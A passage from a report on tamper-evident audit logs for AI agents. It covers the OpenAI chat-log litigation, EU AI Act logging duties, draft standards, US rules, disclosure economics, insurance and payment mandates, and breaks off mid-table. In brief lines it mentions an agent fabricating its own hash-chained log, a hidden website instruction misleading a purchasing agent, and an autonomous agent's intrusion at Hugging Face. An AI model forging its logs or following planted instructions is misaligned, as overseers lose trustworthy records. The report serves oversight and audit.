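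Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that any of this satisfies the GDPR. They say that depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps the data, and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person. Their design leaves the time and the name of the tool readable. At the shop, someone with access to the order system could use a time of 10:02:07 to identify the customer.

The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, covered the most difficult case, blockchains, in guidelines it adopted for public consultation on 8 April 2025. It generally advises against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. It considers encrypted or hashed personal data to be generally still personal data, and does not accept technical impossibility as a reason to ignore people's rights. An operator that publishes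 only the root of a large tree and keeps the entries on its own servers is in a much better position than one that publishes a hash of each customer's details.

### The ChatGPT conversations in court

Once a lawsuit begins, a court may penalize an operator for deleting records. The most prominent AI example is the copyright litigation against OpenAI in a federal court in New York. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other publishers and authors have brought related cases. The news publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and the evidence is in its conversation logs. These logs are not tamper-evident, but a court could demand tamper-evident logs too.

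In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything. On 13 May, however, Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called this an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. The order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in force in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025).

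OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, by agreement between the parties. The company must still keep what it had saved by then, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue to preserve the outputs of certain accounts (MLex, *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets*, 2025).

The parties also disputed which logs the publishers could see. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, but in November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million with identifying details removed. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers themselves expected only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200,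 to be relevant. It argued that the rest would expose people who had asked ChatGPT about their finances, their immigration status or a letter to a partner. Wang had cited a case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records, but OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered them.

Stein rejected the objection on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the documents, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied, masked private information, and set up access controls meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing unrelated conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in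 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts.

The courts treated privacy as a reason to remove names and restrict access, but not to withhold the logs. The GDPR didn't decide the matter because an American court was applying American rules. An operator with customers in both Europe and the United States could therefore face conflicting demands. If the operator had destroyed an encryption key at a user's request after 13 May 2025, it might have violated the court's order.

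In a motion of 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, some of them after the preservation order, and of replacing millions of the logs they had selected for the sample. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not efficiently search its data when it had already done so. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample, find that the full logs would have shown systematic copying, and tell the jury about the deletions. OpenAI replied on 14 August that the publishers had mischaracterized events and routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

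OpenAI now relies on the logs it fought to withhold. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's brief of 23 October, in which the company says its expert found only 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations. That figure means little if the sample was skewed, which makes the motion for sanctions more important. The publishers' request for a ruling without a trial was still pending in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), and no decision on sanctions had been reported by early December.

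A verifiable log could have narrowed this dispute. If OpenAI had given regular checkpoints to a witness since 2023, both sides would know how many conversations it had recorded, and an expert could check whether each one in the sample was still in its original form. The log would not have prevented the deletions or shown what the deleted conversations contained.

### Secrets, customers and intruders

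A useful log entry for the shop's agent contains the shop's instructions, its refund rules and perhaps its purchase prices, all of which would interest a competitor. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log partly because it raises intellectual property questions and the model's provider may forbid customers to record it. Even a checkpoint reveals the number of entries, so a competitor who sees one every evening can estimate how busy the shop's agent is. The shop can avoid this by sending checkpoints only to a witness bound to secrecy.

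Long retention can also put off customers. During the preservation order, the programmer Simon Willison called the order a massive competitive disadvantage for OpenAI. He predicted that paying customers might switch to providers that could still keep their promises to delete data.

Finding and preparing old records also takes time. OpenAI estimated that it would need about 12 weeks to prepare 20 million conversations and 36 weeks for 120 million, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI was arguing for the smaller sample, so these estimates may be too high. It also warned that keeping logs longer, especially deleted chats, creates new risks of data breaches.

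In January 2025, the security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to the internet with more than a million log lines, including chat histories and secret keys. Hash chains and Merkle trees wouldn't prevent such a leak, because they make changes to a log detectable but don't stop anyone from reading it. An operator also has to encrypt the contents, restrict access, and avoid logging passwords and payment keys.

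### Is an operator safer not knowing?

Some operators may conclude that it is best to keep no logs, because a court can't order a company to produce a conversation that nobody kept. The ChatGPT case offers some support for this view. The preservation order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement because, as OpenAI explained, the company never stored their prompts or the replies.

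Missing records can also help a defendant, because the person who sues usually has to prove the claim. If the customer sues the shop over the 360 euros and the harness never had a field for approvals, the customer must find other evidence that an employee approved the refund. But the shop needs the same records for its own claims against the payment company or its insurer. The bank, the model provider and the customer also hold records, so a shop that has none may face a case based entirely on theirs.

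The consequences of losing records differ by jurisdiction.

In United States federal courts, a party must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume the records were unfavorable, or decide the case against the party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court in New York confirmed that even gross negligence is not enough for such a presumption. The rule does not punish a company for never having created a record, or for routine deletion before it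 could reasonably expect a lawsuit. Violating a preservation order carries more risk, because Rule 37(b) allows separate penalties for disobeying the court. The publishers invoke both rules against OpenAI.

In England and Wales, as soon as a lawsuit is contemplated, lawyers must tell their clients to preserve relevant documents, including electronic ones scheduled for deletion. A judge may draw unfavorable conclusions from the loss of these documents, and may dismiss the case of a party that made a fair trial impossible by deliberately destroying them.

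**European Union.** Each member state has its own rules of civil procedure, and most don't allow demands for documents as broad as those in American courts. The revised Product Liability Directive introduces a limited version for products, including software and AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective until the defendant proves otherwise. The court has to keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so it wouldn't help the customer who lost 360 euros, and it applies mainly to manufacturers. A manufacturer whose AI product injures someone could still be worse off with no log than with an embarrassing one.

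Keeping few records is therefore safest for an operator that has no legal duty to log, expects no dispute, and is unlikely to need the evidence itself. The operator of an agent that handles payments or medical decisions rarely meets all three conditions. Deleting records after a complaint arrives is riskiest, and checkpoints held by outsiders make such deletions harder to hide. These checkpoints also expose innocent deletions, so an operator should be able to explain each one. It can prepare by setting a deletion schedule in advance, recording each deletion and its reason as a new entry, and suspending the schedule as soon as a customer threatens to sue.

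## What must operators log by law, and from when?

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty to log what an AI system does. The duty covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, takes effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and does not require the log to be tamper-evident. The United States has no general equivalent, although its securities firms have had to protect electronic records against changes since the 1990s.

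### Three articles on logs

The Act divides logging duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. An operator that builds a system for its own use is both.

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. This is a rule about design, so it falls on the provider.
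- **Article 19** requires providers to keep these logs, as far as the logs are under their control.
- **Article 26(6)** requires the same of deployers.

Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Failing to do so can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. If a bank rents a credit-scoring system and the log stays on the supplier's servers, the supplier has to keep that log, and the bank has to keep only the logs "under its control". Six months may be too short for disputes that arise later, such as those over mortgages.

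A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The shop's refund agent fits neither list, so the shop will have no duty to log under these articles even after they take effect.

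The Act leaves most of the log's contents open. The log must record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help monitor the system after its sale, and help deployers supervise its operation. The only fixed list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, wrongly presents similar items as the minimum for all high-risk systems.

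*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log entries (inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors) are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which those entries don't capture. This is the paper's reading of Article 12, not a court's, but it fits the example of the shop's log, which had no approval field.

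### Does the Act require tamper evidence?

Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures, witnesses or any other protection against later changes. A bank could keep its log in an ordinary file that its staff can edit and still comply with the wording. Editing an entry would arguably breach the duty to keep the log, since the original would be gone, but a regulator would have no reliable way to detect the edit.

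Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. At best this protects a log against intruders, but not against the operator, which is neither a third party nor unauthorized. The Act also doesn't require a second writer, so a regulator that requests the log may receive only what the harness recorded.

### The new dates

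These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Its stated reasons for the new dates are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amended Article 113 applies the new dates to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain all three logging articles. Guides that still give August 2026 for these duties are out of date.

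Some systems will remain exempt after these dates. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling copies without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An AI agent may not stay exempt for long, because replacing its underlying model could well count as a significant change.

The amendment also allows exceptions for Annex I products. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These include the provider's logging duties in Articles 12 and 19 but not the deployer's duty in Article 26. A hospital might therefore still have to keep the logs of an AI medical device whose manufacturer follows different rules on what to record. Machinery, such as industrial robots,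 moves almost entirely to its own regulation. The Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation, including one on keeping logs, by 2 August 2028.

### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards are meant to specify what Article 12 leaves open. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

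ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that it had reached its final draft by June 2026, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version, less than six months before the Annex III duties begin.

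The other standard, prEN 18229-1, comes from the European standards bodies and is at an earlier stage. Its May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national members for comment, and StandICT.eu also listed the standard as a draft in September. It is intended mainly for organizations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. Neither standard's public summary mentions tamper evidence, so until the final texts appear, an operator can't assume that following them will produce a log that outsiders can check.

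### What the internet drafts require

Several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, go further than the AI Act on tamper evidence. None of them is law or a finished standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed.

The most advanced is AIMS, which describes how AI agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. It began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by engineers from companies including Amazon's cloud division, Okta and OpenAI. In September 2026, an IETF working group adopted the proposal and replaced it with AIMS, according to the proposal's status page. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change or be abandoned.

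Zhao quotes the AIMS requirement that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident" and points out that it binds only those who choose to implement the draft. The June version (Kasselman, 2026, in *AI-Auth*) has the same requirement but doesn't specify a method or call for an outside witness, and it leaves retention to the operator's security policy. An operator could presumably comply with a hash chain that it alone holds and can rebuild.

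The draft also lists seven things each log must record:

- the agent's identity
- the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and whether it was allowed
- the time and a reference number
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, with the cause

Zhao notes that the list includes the action but not the details that determine its effect. For the shop, a compliant entry could record that the agent requested a refund and had permission, but omit the amount of 400 euros.

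Two other drafts are individual proposals that no working group has adopted. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) describes a file that contains a hash-chained log, an optional signature and a small program to verify them. The hash covers the type of action, the tool's name, the cost, the time and a few reference fields. It leaves out the tool's inputs and outputs so that software can shorten outputs or remove passwords without breaking the chain. But if the shop stored the refund amount among the inputs, it could change 400 to 40 and the program would still report that the log was intact. Hashing the inputs after removing the passwords would have avoided this. Stone acknowledges that an agent controlling its own logging can fabricate a valid chain, and recommends a separate logging process.

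*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a stricter format, in which each hash covers the whole previous record and a high-risk system must write a record before it moves money. For agents with a verified identity, the draft recommends that a separate component write the log. The log stores only a hash of the tool's parameters, so an auditor would need to get the 400-euro figure from another system and check it against the hash.

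Sharif's account of the law is unreliable. The August 2026 version still gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty and wrongly says that Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognized standards. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as an AI life cycle standard and prEN 18229-1 as a transparency standard, although both are about logging. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's statement that its log "follows an IETF draft" without knowing which draft it is and what its hashes cover.

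### The United States: incident reports and protected records

The main US state laws on advanced AI require companies to report incidents, not to keep continuous logs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. They must report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

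A company writes an incident report itself, after the event. It needs good internal records to do so, but neither law requires it to record each action as it happens or to make those records tamper-evident. Neither law covers businesses that only use someone else's model, such as the shop.

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which had become law by 4 December.

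A much older federal rule does require protected records. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. From 1997, a firm that stored required records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. In 2022, the SEC added the option of ordinary storage, provided the system keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, including who made it, so that the original can be recreated.

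The rule covers specified records, including communications about the firm's business, which firms must generally keep for three years. If a broker's AI agent emails a customer about a trade, the firm must keep the email but not necessarily the tool calls that led to it.

Rule 17a-4 shows that a regulator can require protected records across a whole industry, but it doesn't protect them the way a verifiable log does. The firm chooses and runs the storage system, or hires a company to do so, and no witness has to hold checkpoints. An examiner who doubts a record still has to trust that the system worked as described.

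### Who has no duty today

The table applies these rules to five operators as of December 2026.

| Operator | Duty now | Later change | Must outsiders be able to verify the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop with a refund agent | No AI-specific duty to log | None scheduled | No |
| EU bank that assesses credit with AI | General rules on IT logs | AI Act logs from 2 December 2027, unless the system is exempt | No |
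| EU hospital with an AI medical device | No logging duty under the AI Act yet | AI Act logs from 2 August 2028, with possible exceptions for the manufacturer | No |
| US developer of a very large model | Incident reports in California | Incident reports in New York from 1 January 2027 | No |
| US broker-dealer with an AI agent | Protected storage of specified records | None scheduled | No, though the firm must prevent or record changes |

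The bank's existing duty comes from the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which since January 2025 have required banks and insurers to protect the logs of their IT systems against tampering and deletion. Like the SEC's rule, they make the firm protect its records but don't give a customer or a court a way to check them independently.

The law does not require any of the five to give checkpoints to a witness or arrange for a second writer, even where it requires them to keep a log. An operator can still commit to either by contract, for example with an insurer or with a customer that demands certification under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents.

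## Why would an operator adopt verifiable logs before it has to?

An operator gains from a verifiable log if customers, insurers or opponents in a dispute would otherwise assume the worst about the operator. Economists have studied this kind of situation since 1981, and their models help explain which operators should adopt such logs first. Adoption for AI agents is still low, and much of the evidence comes from people who sell logging tools.

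### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may reveal unflattering facts about their products even when no law requires it. They assumed that revealing a fact costs nothing, that buyers can check it, and that buyers know the seller has the information.

Suppose many companies sell refund agents whose quality scores range evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If every company stays silent, buyers expect 50, so every company above 50 gains by revealing its score. The companies still silent then average 25, so buyers pay them only 25, and those above 25 now gain by revealing their scores. This continues until all but the worst have revealed their scores.

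Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model in 1983. The table compares the outcomes with no cost and with a cost of 10.

| Round | Price of a silent company, no cost | Who reveals | Price of a silent company, cost of 10 | Who reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Above 50 | 50 | Above 60 |
| 2 | 25 | Above 25 | 30 | Above 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Above 12.5 | 20 | Above 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Above 6.25 | 15 | Above 25 |
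| End | 0 | Everyone above 0 | 10 | Above 20 |

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of teaching slides from Stanford University, gives the condition for the end point:

*T* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*]

Here *x* is quality, *c* is the cost of revealing it, *T* is the score at which a company is indifferent between revealing and staying silent, and the right-hand side is the average quality of the silent companies. If scores are spread evenly from 0, that average is *T*/2, so *T* − 10 = *T*/2 and *T* = 20. A company with a score of exactly 20 ends up with 20 − 10 = 10 if it reveals its score, and with the silent companies' price, also 10, if it doesn't.

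In this example the threshold is always twice the cost, and nobody reveals anything if the cost is 50 or more. Zhu points out in *Verrecchia (1983)* that the cost may fall over time, which lowers the threshold. If the cost fell from 10 to 5, companies with scores between 10 and 20 would start to reveal them.

A verifiable log takes very little computing to run, so *c* comes mainly from the secrets and personal data the log could expose. Companies in other fields withhold information for similar reasons. Smith cites studies in which companies blacked out parts of contracts they had to file with the US securities regulator, or declined to give investors amounts, places and dates.

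Silence can also be harmless because buyers don't know whether a company has anything to reveal. Ronald Dye described this case in 1985. If a share *p* of companies has no evidence to show and cannot prove that it has none, a company with a bad score can hide among them. For the same even spread, and with no cost of disclosure, the threshold satisfies

*p*(*T* − 50) + (1 − *p*)*T*²/200 = 0

In this version, *T* is also the price buyers pay a silent company. That price is about 49, almost the average for the whole market, when 90 percent of companies have no evidence. It falls to 41 when half have none and to 24 when only 10 percent have none.

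The market for AI agents is probably close to the 90 percent case. None of the sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps an append-only log written by something outside the framework, so a buyer can infer almost nothing from a particular vendor's lack of one. The first vendors to adopt such a log gain little from their competitors not having one, but each new adopter makes the lack of a log look slightly worse. If the model is right, adoption should start slowly and then speed up.

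### Buyers who trust silence too much

The models also depend on buyers drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender learned a secret number and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

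Senders revealed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not skeptical enough about the numbers they didn't see, unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders anticipated this accurately on average, and they withheld more when they expected a more generous guess.

Buyers who are this generous to silent companies overpay. Suppose, in the refund agent example, that disclosure is free but buyers always assume a silent company has a score of 30. Every company below 30 then stays silent. Their true average is 15, so buyers pay twice what these agents are worth on average.

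A corporate purchase differs from a laboratory game. A large customer has a security team whose job is to be suspicious, and it can ask for the log. But a company that buys two or three agents rarely finds out what a silent vendor was hiding, so it doesn't get the repeated feedback that made the receivers in the game more skeptical. Small buyers such as the shop are probably the least likely to object when a vendor discloses nothing.

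### Committing before anyone knows the outcome

The companies in these models look at their score first and then decide whether to reveal it. An operator that gives checkpoints to a witness has to decide before it knows whether the entries will help or hurt it. When the shop's checkpoint goes out on Monday evening, nobody has complained yet. If the shop stops sending checkpoints after a bad week, the witness will notice.

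This makes the promise more believable but weakens the reason to make it. Smith notes that disclosure doesn't change the average price in these models, because good news raises the price by as much as bad news lowers it. A company that doesn't yet know its score can expect a price of 50 with or without disclosure. If disclosure costs 10, the company would reveal its score in 80 percent of cases, so it expects to spend 8 and keep 42. It would therefore promise never to disclose anything if it could.

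A commitment to keep logs therefore has to do more than change buyers' beliefs about the average operator. It might make staff more careful or settle disputes on better terms.

Suppose an operator faces ten disputes over equal sums and is at fault in two. Without reliable evidence, it settles each dispute for half the loss, paying the equivalent of five full losses. With a log that proves who was at fault, it pays the full loss in two disputes and nothing in the other eight, which saves it the equivalent of three losses. The two customers with good claims also do better, since they recover everything instead of half.

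The result depends on how often the operator is at fault. If *s* is the share of the loss it pays in a typical settlement, *f* is the share of disputes in which it is at fault, and *n* is the number of disputes, the log saves it

*n*(*s* − *f*)

losses, less the cost of keeping the log. With *s* at one half, an operator at fault in five of the ten disputes breaks even before costs, and one at fault in seven loses two by having proof. A verifiable log is therefore most attractive to operators that believe they are better than their opponents assume.

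If the other side already knows that the operator is at fault in only two cases out of ten, it may accept a fifth of the loss each time. Ten settlements then cost the operator as much as two full losses, which is what it would pay with a log, so the log saves only lawyers' fees. Smith describes the same effect. The log reduces what the operator pays in settlements when the other side overestimates how often the operator is at fault, and in a new field such as AI agents, few people know the true rate.

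An operator would do even better if it could choose when to show its log, but only while the other side doesn't know the log exists. It could produce the record in the eight disputes it wins and settle the other two for half, paying the equivalent of one loss in total. Once customers know about the log, they will read a missing record as an admission, and a court can order the operator to produce it, so the operator pays for two full losses again.

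The calculation also depends on the log being enough to establish who was at fault. For the coffee machine, establishing fault would require the payment company's and the model provider's records as well as the shop's log.

### Does a log win customers?

Brian Kuan wrote halo-record, an open-source Python package that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. "Vendors volunteer because it closes deals," Kuan told Zorz (*Halo-record*, 2026). Kuan has a financial interest in this claim, since he plans to fund the work with a paid witness service.

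A large company that wants to buy an agent usually sends the vendor security questions, including what the agent does with the company's data. The vendor can answer with a written description or with a log that the customer can verify. Kuan argues that a vendor shouldn't just ask the customer to trust the vendor's own logs. He contrasts this with SOC 2, a common review of a service company's controls, for which the company must hire an independent auditor.

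Kuan's account of uptake is much more modest. The adopters so far are "mostly engineers and security researchers kicking the tires". The package's own page, *halo-record*, says that in security reviews "today a written assurance still passes" and describes the project as a bet that this will change. If a written assurance is still enough, few vendors need the log to pass a review.

No figures show that vendors with verifiable logs sell more agents. To find out, someone would have to compare the sales of similar vendors with and without such logs, or ask buyers why they chose their vendor. Until then, Kuan's statement is the only support for the claim, and the project's own page is evidence against it.

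The package is easy to install because a developer only has to add one line of code to the agent. It can also take in records from gateways and other logging tools. It replaces the arguments of each call with a hash and a redacted summary, which reduces the risk of leaking secrets. But the redaction matches only common patterns, such as the format of a credit card number, so it could miss a customer's description of an illness.

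### Insurance and the AIUC-1 standard

An insurer that pays for an AI agent's mistakes has an interest in good records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup founded on this idea, launched in 2025 with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, and that insurers "can often enforce that you do take certain steps" to become certified.

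ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced the first insurance policy for voice agents backed by AIUC-1. Its platform runs more than three million voice agents, though not all of them are necessarily insured. Two auditing organizations, Schellman and BSI, now work on AIUC-1 certification. According to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI assesses a company's governance, policies and operational controls.

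Companies are adopting the certificate, but a certified company may still have a log that its staff can edit. Kuan names AIUC-1 among the standards that "now require tamper-evident runtime logging". However, a copy of the logging rule from April 2026, in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, lists protection against tampering only as a supplemental item that the operator "may include". The rule as a whole is mandatory, and its core items are to log inputs, outputs and processing steps and to store the logs with access controls and suitable retention periods.

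The standard changes often. According to AERF (2026), the item on tampering had a new number by May, so Kuan may have had a later version in mind. AERF is a project with its own format for signed records, and it has asked AIUC to name that format as an example of acceptable evidence. Like Kuan, AERF has an interest in a strict reading of the rule.

Even a company that adopts the supplemental item might not have a witness. The April copy calls for logs that are "tamper-evident and independently verifiable", but lists a screenshot of write-once storage, hashed entries or append-only database settings as typical evidence. The company could run all of these itself. A yearly screenshot shows an auditor that a setting was on that day, but not that the log is unchanged since the agent's harness wrote it.

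Another weakness of the certificate is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is a fair answer as long as AIUC carries enough of the risk.

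Other insurers seem to be at an earlier stage. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that they are still working out whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker, and who is liable when its actions cause a loss. Kuan says insurers are also starting to ask about logs. No insurer appears to have published a lower premium for operators whose logs outsiders can verify. Such a discount would be the clearest sign that insurance gives operators a reason to adopt these logs.

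### Payments that carry their own proof

Payment disputes give operators a more concrete reason to keep signed records. When a customer denies ordering something online, the merchant often has to show that the customer authorized the payment. This gets harder when an AI agent placed the order, because the customer never clicked a button.

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for purchases that agents make on behalf of people. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed instructions. If the customer is present, they sign the final shopping cart, including the price. If they are away, they sign instructions beforehand that limit what the agent can buy, for example by setting a maximum price. The bank and the card network receive a separate mandate showing that an agent took part.

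Suppose the customer in the refund example had told their own agent to buy a coffee machine for no more than 450 euros. If the agent paid 520 euros, the customer's signed mandate would show that it had exceeded its limit. If it paid 400 euros and the customer later denied placing the order, the shop could produce the mandate. The shop couldn't have forged it, because it doesn't have the customer's key.

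A mandate proves much less than a full log. It shows what the customer permitted, but not why the agent chose a particular machine or whether a hidden instruction on a website misled it. It also wouldn't settle the dispute about the 400-euro refund, because the protocol deals with purchases. The shop could get equivalent evidence by requiring an employee's signature on each refund above 100 euros, which would show at once whether anyone had approved the payment.

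More than 60 organizations, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, backed the protocol at its launch. That is far more institutional support than any general log format for agents has. But announcements of support don't show how many payments carry mandates or how often a mandate has settled a dispute. The motive is still among the most convincing, because each party to a payment can lose money when evidence is missing and can refuse to deal with agents that don't provide it.

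### Getting ready for the law, and finding faults faster

Some operators may want to be ready before the AI Act's logging duties begin in December 2027. Much of the visible activity comes from suppliers, such as Sharif, whose draft log format lists the Act among the requirements it addresses. But the Act doesn't require tamper evidence, so an operator that only wants to comply can keep an ordinary log. Early adoption makes more sense for an operator that expects stricter rules later, or that would otherwise have to rebuild its software at short notice to add a second writer.

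Faster investigation is a better reason, because the operator benefits even if no outsider ever reads the log. Kuan cites the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an autonomous agent carried out roughly 17,600 actions over five days. By Kuan's account, the company reported that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical and that it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Zorz calculates that reading one action per minute would take a person twelve days without a break.

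The case supports keeping detailed records that software can search more than it supports hash chains, because a searchable log speeds up an investigation whether or not it is tamper-evident. Hashes and outside checkpoints serve the narrower purpose of showing that the intruder didn't rewrite the record before leaving. A company investigating an ordinary software error rarely has to worry about that.

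### Crash recorders in cars

The car industry offers a precedent, where event data recorders spread without a legal requirement. A recorder saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking and seat belt use. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that about 64 percent of new light vehicles of the 2005 model year had one. In 2006, NHTSA set rules for what a recorder must capture, but only for manufacturers that chose to install one.

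In 2012, NHTSA proposed making event data recorders compulsory. It estimated that about 96 percent of new cars and light trucks of the 2013 model year already had them. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because the figure had reached 99.6 percent for the 2017 model year and it no longer saw a need for a requirement.

The manufacturers were under some pressure, since a proposed requirement was pending for more than six years. They also already had most of the equipment. Federal rules required airbags, which need a computer that measures the crash. Adding some memory to that computer cost little, so the cost *c* in Verrecchia's model was close to zero.

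Carmakers also had less to fear from the data than an AI operator does. A crash recorder mostly documents what the driver did, and it can protect the manufacturer by showing, for instance, that the driver never braked. The shop's log documents what the shop's own agent and staff did, so the shop has more reason to hesitate. AI operators are most like carmakers when the log will usually show that someone else made the mistake, such as a customer who gave the agent a false order number.

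A car's crash recorder has no hash chain, but the manufacturer can't easily rewrite the data after a crash because the device is in the owner's car. The owner's possession of the car therefore provides some of the protection that a witness would. A log that an operator keeps on its own server lacks that protection.

### Website certificates

Certificate Transparency is technically much closer to a verifiable AI log. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks.

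Google engineers responded with a system of public, append-only logs built on Merkle trees. Authorities submit each certificate to these logs, so website owners can look for certificates they never requested. The table shows how the system spread.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
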